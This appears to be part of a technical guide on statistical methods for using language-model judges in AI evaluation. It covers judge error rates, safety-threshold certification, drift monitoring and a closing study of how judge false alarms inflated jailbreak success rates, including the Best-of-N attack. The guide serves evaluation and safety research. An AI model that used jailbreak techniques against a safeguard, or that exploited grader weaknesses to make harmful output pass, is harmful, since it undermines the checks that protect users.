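In the third step, one accurate grader can outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose half of the responses are good. One grader, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, passes a response. Two other graders, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70, fail it. The odds that the response is good are (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.30 / 0.70)² = 1.65, which is a probability of 62%.

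The pattern of agreement among three graders contains enough information to estimate their error rates without knowing the correct labels. Three pass/fail graders can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which gives seven independent proportions. There are seven unknowns to estimate from them, the true pass rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Two graders give only three independent proportions, which are too few to estimate the five unknowns.

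In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two graders are enough to estimate error rates without true labels if both assess two populations with different true rates. In an AI evaluation, the graders could be a person and a judge, and the populations could be the responses of models A and B. This gives six proportions for six unknowns (two pass rates and two pairs of error rates). However, the method assumes that each grader has the same error rates on both models (no differential error), which is often what the team most needs to check.

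### What happens when judges share mistakes

Latent-class models usually assume that graders' errors are independent once the true grade is known. For three graders, this means that

share that all three pass = θ × (product of the sensitivities) + (1 − θ) × (product of the false-pass rates),

where a grader's false-pass rate is 1 minus its specificity. If several judges make the same mistakes, the model can interpret their agreement as accuracy.

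Suppose 30% of B's responses are good, 20% are bad but persuasive, and 50% are plainly bad. Three judges can't tell persuasive responses from good ones. Each passes 95% of the responses in these two groups and 5% of the plainly bad ones, with no other connection between their errors. A latent-class model would fit these verdicts perfectly, but its estimates would be wrong:

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
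|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 30% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The model has correctly divided the responses into two groups, but according to whether they seem good rather than whether they are good. Adding more judges with the same weakness would make the estimates more precise but no more accurate. With four or more graders, an analyst can test whether the independence assumption fits the data, but it would fit the data from these judges too. Human labels could reveal the error if the people providing them can recognise persuasive but wrong answers.

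Language-model judges seem to share mistakes. Ba and colleagues call this "correlation collapse" and suggest that overlapping training data and similar safety training contribute to it. The majority verdict of their 17 judges was wrong on 23% of MMLU items and disagreed with human voters on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. If 17 judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be wrong only 4% of the time. For that majority to be wrong 23% of the time, each judge would have to be right only about 59% of the time.

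Ba and colleagues also used the uncertainty from a Dawid-Skene model to rank the panels' verdicts. Of the half that the model was most certain about, 9% were wrong on MMLU and 22% on Chatbot Arena. The MMLU figure is more reliable because MMLU has an answer key. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the panels' verdicts, not from correlations between individual judges' errors. Still, it is a strong reason not to replace human labels with a latent-class model of judges alone.

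### Setting limits on the judge's errors

A team with a few trusted human labels can combine them with the judge's scores in one likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on how good or bad the judge can be. They estimate failure rates, but the method works the same way for pass rates. Each response contributes one of these probabilities:

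| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans pass, judge passes | θ × sensitivity |
| Humans pass, judge fails | θ × (1 − sensitivity) |
| Humans fail, judge passes | (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) |
| Humans fail, judge fails | (1 − θ) × specificity |
| No human label, judge passes | J × θ + (1 − specificity) |
| No human label, judge fails | specificity − J × θ |

The analyst adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all responses and finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that maximize the total. In large samples, the resulting estimate of θ is exactly as precise as the one from PPI++.

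With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible. Shen and colleagues therefore keep sensitivity and specificity within set limits. These limits can come from outside knowledge, but their experiments use 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled subset. For model B, with 60 good and 140 bad labelled responses, the limits would be about 0.84 to 0.93 for sensitivity and 0.65 to 0.74 for specificity.

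Their theory covers the simpler case where the analyst fixes both error rates at exact values. If those values are right, the variance is

human-only variance / (1 + r² × judge-only responses / labelled responses),

where r is again the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For model B, this gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for PPI++. But if the analyst fixed the specificity at 0.75 instead of the true 0.70, the estimated pass rate would be about 3.5 points too high, and more data from the same mix of labelled and judge-only responses would not reduce the bias. Once the assumed specificity is off by more than about 2.7 points, the method has a larger average squared error than PPI++. When failures are rare, the most important number to get right is how often the judge flags acceptable responses, because nearly all responses are acceptable.

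Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot. With limits, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++, which is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. They also divided the responses into groups by the judge's confidence and set separate limits for each group. This reduced the squared error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe responses, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

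The gains from the limits alone are small, perhaps because the limits come from the same labels that the likelihood already uses. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse. The limits are also fairly tight. If each 75% interval contains its true value 75% of the time, both will contain their true values only about 56% of the time.

A team with no human labels for the models it is comparing can also use outside knowledge to set limits on the judge's error rates. Suppose earlier audits suggest that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. The judge passes 60% of A's responses and 48% of B's. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to every combination of error rates within these limits gives a pass rate of 42% to 58% for A and 22% to 38% for B. Leaving sampling error aside, A's pass rate is at least three points higher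 than B's, even if the judge's error rates differ between them. This conclusion depends on the limits holding for both new models, which Fiedler's measurements show is risky to assume.

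## How can a judge be used to certify a safety threshold or track a system over time?

Many safety evaluations end in a decision, such as whether to release a system under a rule that fewer than 5% of its responses may be harmful. Teams usually make this decision with a one-sided hypothesis test, which starts by assuming that the harmful rate is at or above the limit. The team certifies the system only if its data would be unlikely under that assumption. The test therefore requires evidence of safety, just as a test of practical equivalence requires evidence of equivalence.

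The team can make two mistakes. Wrongful certification (a type I error) releases a system that breaks the limit. Wrongful refusal (a type II error) holds back a system that meets it, which wastes time and may keep a useful product from its users. The team caps the chance of wrongful certification in advance, usually at 5%, or lower if the harm would be severe. The chance of wrongful refusal then depends on the number of labels, the judge's accuracy and how far the system is below the limit. A refusal doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because the team may have had too few labels.

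### Converting the limit

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses (its catch rate) and 3% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). If a pass means "harmless", this is a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.97. By the error-rate equation, the share of responses it flags from a system exactly at the 5% limit is

0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% = 4.5% + 2.85% = 7.35%.

The team should therefore compare the flagged rate with 7.35%. If it used 5%, it would refuse most systems with a true harmful rate above 2.3%. With a judge that catches only half of the harmful responses and flags 1% of the harmless ones, the same mistake could let through a system with a true harmful rate of 8%, because that judge would flag only 3.45% of responses from a system at the 5% limit.

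The 7.35% is only an estimate, because the team has to measure the judge's error rates. Suppose it has 500 randomly chosen human-labelled responses and 10,000 others that only the judge has graded. For a system at the limit, about 25 of the labelled responses would be harmful and 475 harmless. The uncertainty in the comparison then has three sources:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share (rounded) |
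|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 0.0735 × 0.9265 / 10,000 | 0.0000068 | 10% |
| Catch rate | 0.05² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 25 | 0.0000090 | 13% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.95² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 475 | 0.0000553 | 78% |

When failures are rare, the estimated harmful rate usually depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. A system with a flagged rate of 7.35% has an estimated harmful rate of 5% if the judge's false-alarm rate is 3% and its catch rate is 90%. Lowering the false-alarm rate by one point, to 2%, raises the estimate to 6.1%, while lowering the catch rate by ten points, to 80%, raises it only to 5.6%. With 475 harmless labels, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate is about 1.5 points either way.

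The standard error is 0.84 points. To keep the chance of wrongful certification at 5%, the team subtracts 1.645 standard errors from 7.35% and certifies the system only if the judge flags less than 5.96% of its responses. Even with unlimited judge scores, the standard error would fall only to 0.80 points.

### The test in *Noisy but Valid*

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed this test for language models in *Noisy but Valid*. The analyst estimates the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on the human-labelled responses and uses them to convert the limit into an equivalent flagged rate. The analyst then lowers the converted limit to allow for all three sources of uncertainty and compares it with the flagged rate on the large judge-graded set.

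They prove that the chance of wrongful certification is at most the chosen level plus an extra term, which shrinks as the square roots of the numbers of judge scores, harmful labels and harmless labels grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem gives no figure for the extra term. The evidence that the chance is at most 5% in a small study therefore comes from their experiments, not from the theorem.

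In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge scores, the test kept wrongful certification under control even when the judge flagged most of the acceptable responses. It also did so on real data. Feng and colleagues certified small language models as classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, counting wrong classifications as failures, and Alpaca-7B, counting unsafe responses as failures. They drew new samples 1,000 times for each setting.

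Wrongful refusals varied much more. The test made fewer of them than human labels alone when the judge was good, and more when it was poor. Feng and colleagues derive the condition for an advantage when judge scores are plentiful. With a catch rate c, a false-alarm rate f, a limit L and a true failure rate θ, it is

(c − f)² > [L² × c(1 − c)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

For the judge in the example, the left side is 0.76. If the limit is 25% and the system's true rate is half the limit, the right side is 0.58, so the judge helps. If the limit is 5% and the true rate is again half the limit, the right side is 1.47, and the team would do better without the judge. With 500 labels, a test on the human labels alone would certify this system about 87% of the time, compared with roughly 79% for the judge-based test. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for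 the judge to help here.

PPI++ makes better use of the same data. At a true rate of 2.5%, it would make the 500 human labels about as informative as 780. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, tests based on PPI usually wrongly refused certification less often than their own test did. They accept the lower power because their test shows how good a judge has to be. But a team can get both benefits by certifying the system only when the upper confidence limit from PPI++ is below 5% and reporting the judge's error rates separately.

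In one of their examples, a team would have wrongly certified a hate-speech classifier that misclassified 41% of posts, above the limit of 30%. Among 25 human-labelled posts, the judge caught all eight of the classifier's errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct classifications, which implied a false-alarm rate of 53%. With that rate, the 30% error limit became a 67% limit on the share of posts the judge could flag. On the large set, the judge flagged only 44.7%, so the classifier would have passed. Using the human labels alone, the team would have correctly refused to certify it.

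Calculating the Rogan-Gladen estimate from the same numbers is a simple check that would have exposed the problem. The estimate is (0.447 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529), or −17%. A rate can't be negative, so the small labelled sample had almost certainly made the judge look worse than it was. A team should investigate an estimate like this before certifying anything.

Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate with very few labels or rare failures, and suggest exact intervals for those cases. If the true harmful rate is 2%, a random sample of 100 labeled responses has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the team couldn't estimate the catch rate. Shen and colleagues set limits on the error rates, which makes the estimates more stable but can make wrongful certification more common if the true rates lie outside those limits.

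### Why a score changes

A certificate applies to one version of a system and one mix of inputs. Once the system is in use, a team usually keeps grading its responses, and a change in the flagged rate can have several causes. In this example, the judge at first flags 6.5% of responses, and then 8.2%:

| What happened | Harmful | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 90% | 3% | 6.5% |
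| The system got worse | 6% | 90% | 3% | 8.2% |
| A new judge version is stricter | 4% | 90% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| A fifth of users ask about a new topic, where the judge flags 12% of harmless responses | 4% | 90% | 4.8% | 8.2% |

The flagged rate alone doesn't show whether the judge, the system or the inputs have changed. The team can test for a change in the judge by having the current judge re-grade old responses, which stay the same whatever happens to the system or its users. It can test for a change in the system by running the old and new versions on the same prompts. If the inputs have changed, the team needs human labels on a sample of the new responses, because the judge may make different errors on them.

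### Checking the results repeatedly

A monitoring team checks its results repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. Repeated attempts at certification have the same problem. If a team submitted ten versions of a system that were all exactly at the limit, with fresh data each time, it would have a 40% chance of certifying at least one.

An anytime-valid method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks the results and whenever it decides to stop. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated 200 evaluations, each checked after every response up to the 3,000th. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in 53.5% of the evaluations. Anytime-valid intervals did so in 99.5%, but they were wider on average at the end. The guarantee applies when the agent stays the same and tasks are drawn independently.

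Many of these methods work like a series of bets. To detect a change in a judge, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each re-grading by

1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap),

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human label. The analyst chooses λ, the size of the bet, from past results only and keeps it small enough that the stake can't become negative. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. If the judge became stricter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ were 0.5, each re-grading would multiply the stake by about 1.05. Without other variation, the stake would pass 20 after 62 re-gradings. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

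### Did the system change, or the judge?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such bets to tell whether the system has got worse or the judge has changed. A cheap judge grades every response, a stronger judge grades a sample, and a system alarm goes off when the corrected scores fall too far. The method also needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses with human labels. After every few new responses, the current strong judge re-grades one randomly chosen anchor, which requires no new human labels.

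The anchors and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge can systematically move the gap between its scores on the anchors and those labels. If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or within a set number of responses after it (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". If only the system alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes after the guard window, the verdict is "system".

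Li tested the method on chat responses and summaries that people had already rated. Each simulated stream had 1,200 responses, with any change introduced at the 300th. There were two real changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt. The table shows the verdicts in 60 streams of each kind, with 200 anchors, one re-grading per five responses and a guard window of 300 responses:

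| What changed | Chat: none / system / judge | Summaries: none / system / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| System | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge version | 0 / 0 / 60 | 10 / 0 / 50 |
| Judge prompt | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| System and judge prompt | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

For comparison, Li ran an ordinary significance test on the anchor gaps after every re-grading. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chat streams and 67% of the summary streams.

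The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so the more lenient judge could not have set it off. Detection also depends on the number of re-gradings. With 50 anchors and one re-grading per 20 responses, the method detected the new judge version in four of 60 streams for each type of text. Even with 200 anchors, detection typically took 498 responses on the chat data, or about 100 re-gradings. Li estimates that the 200-anchor setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything.

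When the system and the judge change together, the procedure is designed to return the verdict "judge", because the system alarm relied on a judge that had changed. A team that stopped there would miss a real decline in the system, so it has to re-audit the judge and then test the system again.

Anchors also can't detect when an unchanged judge makes different errors on new material. Suppose a new version of the system words its harmless answers more cautiously, and the judge's false-alarm rate on them falls from 3% to 1%. The flagged rate would drop from 6.5% to 4.6% without any reduction in harmful responses, and the anchor scores would not change. Li notes that the human labels become outdated if the standard of quality changes, and that pooling all topics makes the method less likely to detect a change confined to one of them.

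### When to repeat the audit

These limits determine what a team needs to redo after each kind of change:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge version | Re-grade the old labelled responses with both versions and recalculate the error rates |
| New judge prompt, same grading standard | Do the same with both prompts |
| New grading standard | Have people and the judge grade the responses again |
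| New task, topic or type of input | Have people label a random sample of the new responses |
| New evaluated model or version | Have people label a random sample of its responses |

A team can cheaply re-grade old responses before switching to a new judge. It should also re-grade them on a schedule, because a provider may update a judge without announcing it. New human labels cost more, but the team needs them when the responses themselves have changed.

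*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which judge error changed a safety result. The study compared attacks that try to make language models comply with harmful requests. One of them, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and collects up to 10,000 responses. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. In the comparison the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

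A judge that flags 3% of harmless responses seems accurate when it grades one response per request. But if an attack samples 100 responses to the same request, all of them harmless, and the judge's errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one. The attack would then appear to succeed on nearly every request, even against a perfectly safe model. The judge therefore needs a new audit whenever the number of attempts changes, even if the judge, the prompt and the model stay the same.

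The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful, so it can only lower the rate. The study could not count the harmful responses that the initial judge missed, because people labelled only the responses that this judge had flagged. The correction also suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged response, because if the judge flags several responses to one request, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is higher.

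People labelled 6,642 flagged responses and considered 1,437 of them harmful. The researchers tested four other safety judges on a subset in which half of the responses were harmful. For requests with no added attack, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on responses from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by attack and type of harm. The initial filter had removed most of the clear refusals, so these judges would probably do better on unfiltered responses.

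A judge's accuracy can also vary with task length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% on the longest, though length may not have been the only cause. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark, correcting four agents' success rates with one shared set of judge error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 points and never put the agents in the right order in 250 repetitions. More labels from the original agents would not have helped, because the benchmark assumed that the judge's average error rates on those agents were already known exactly. When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.
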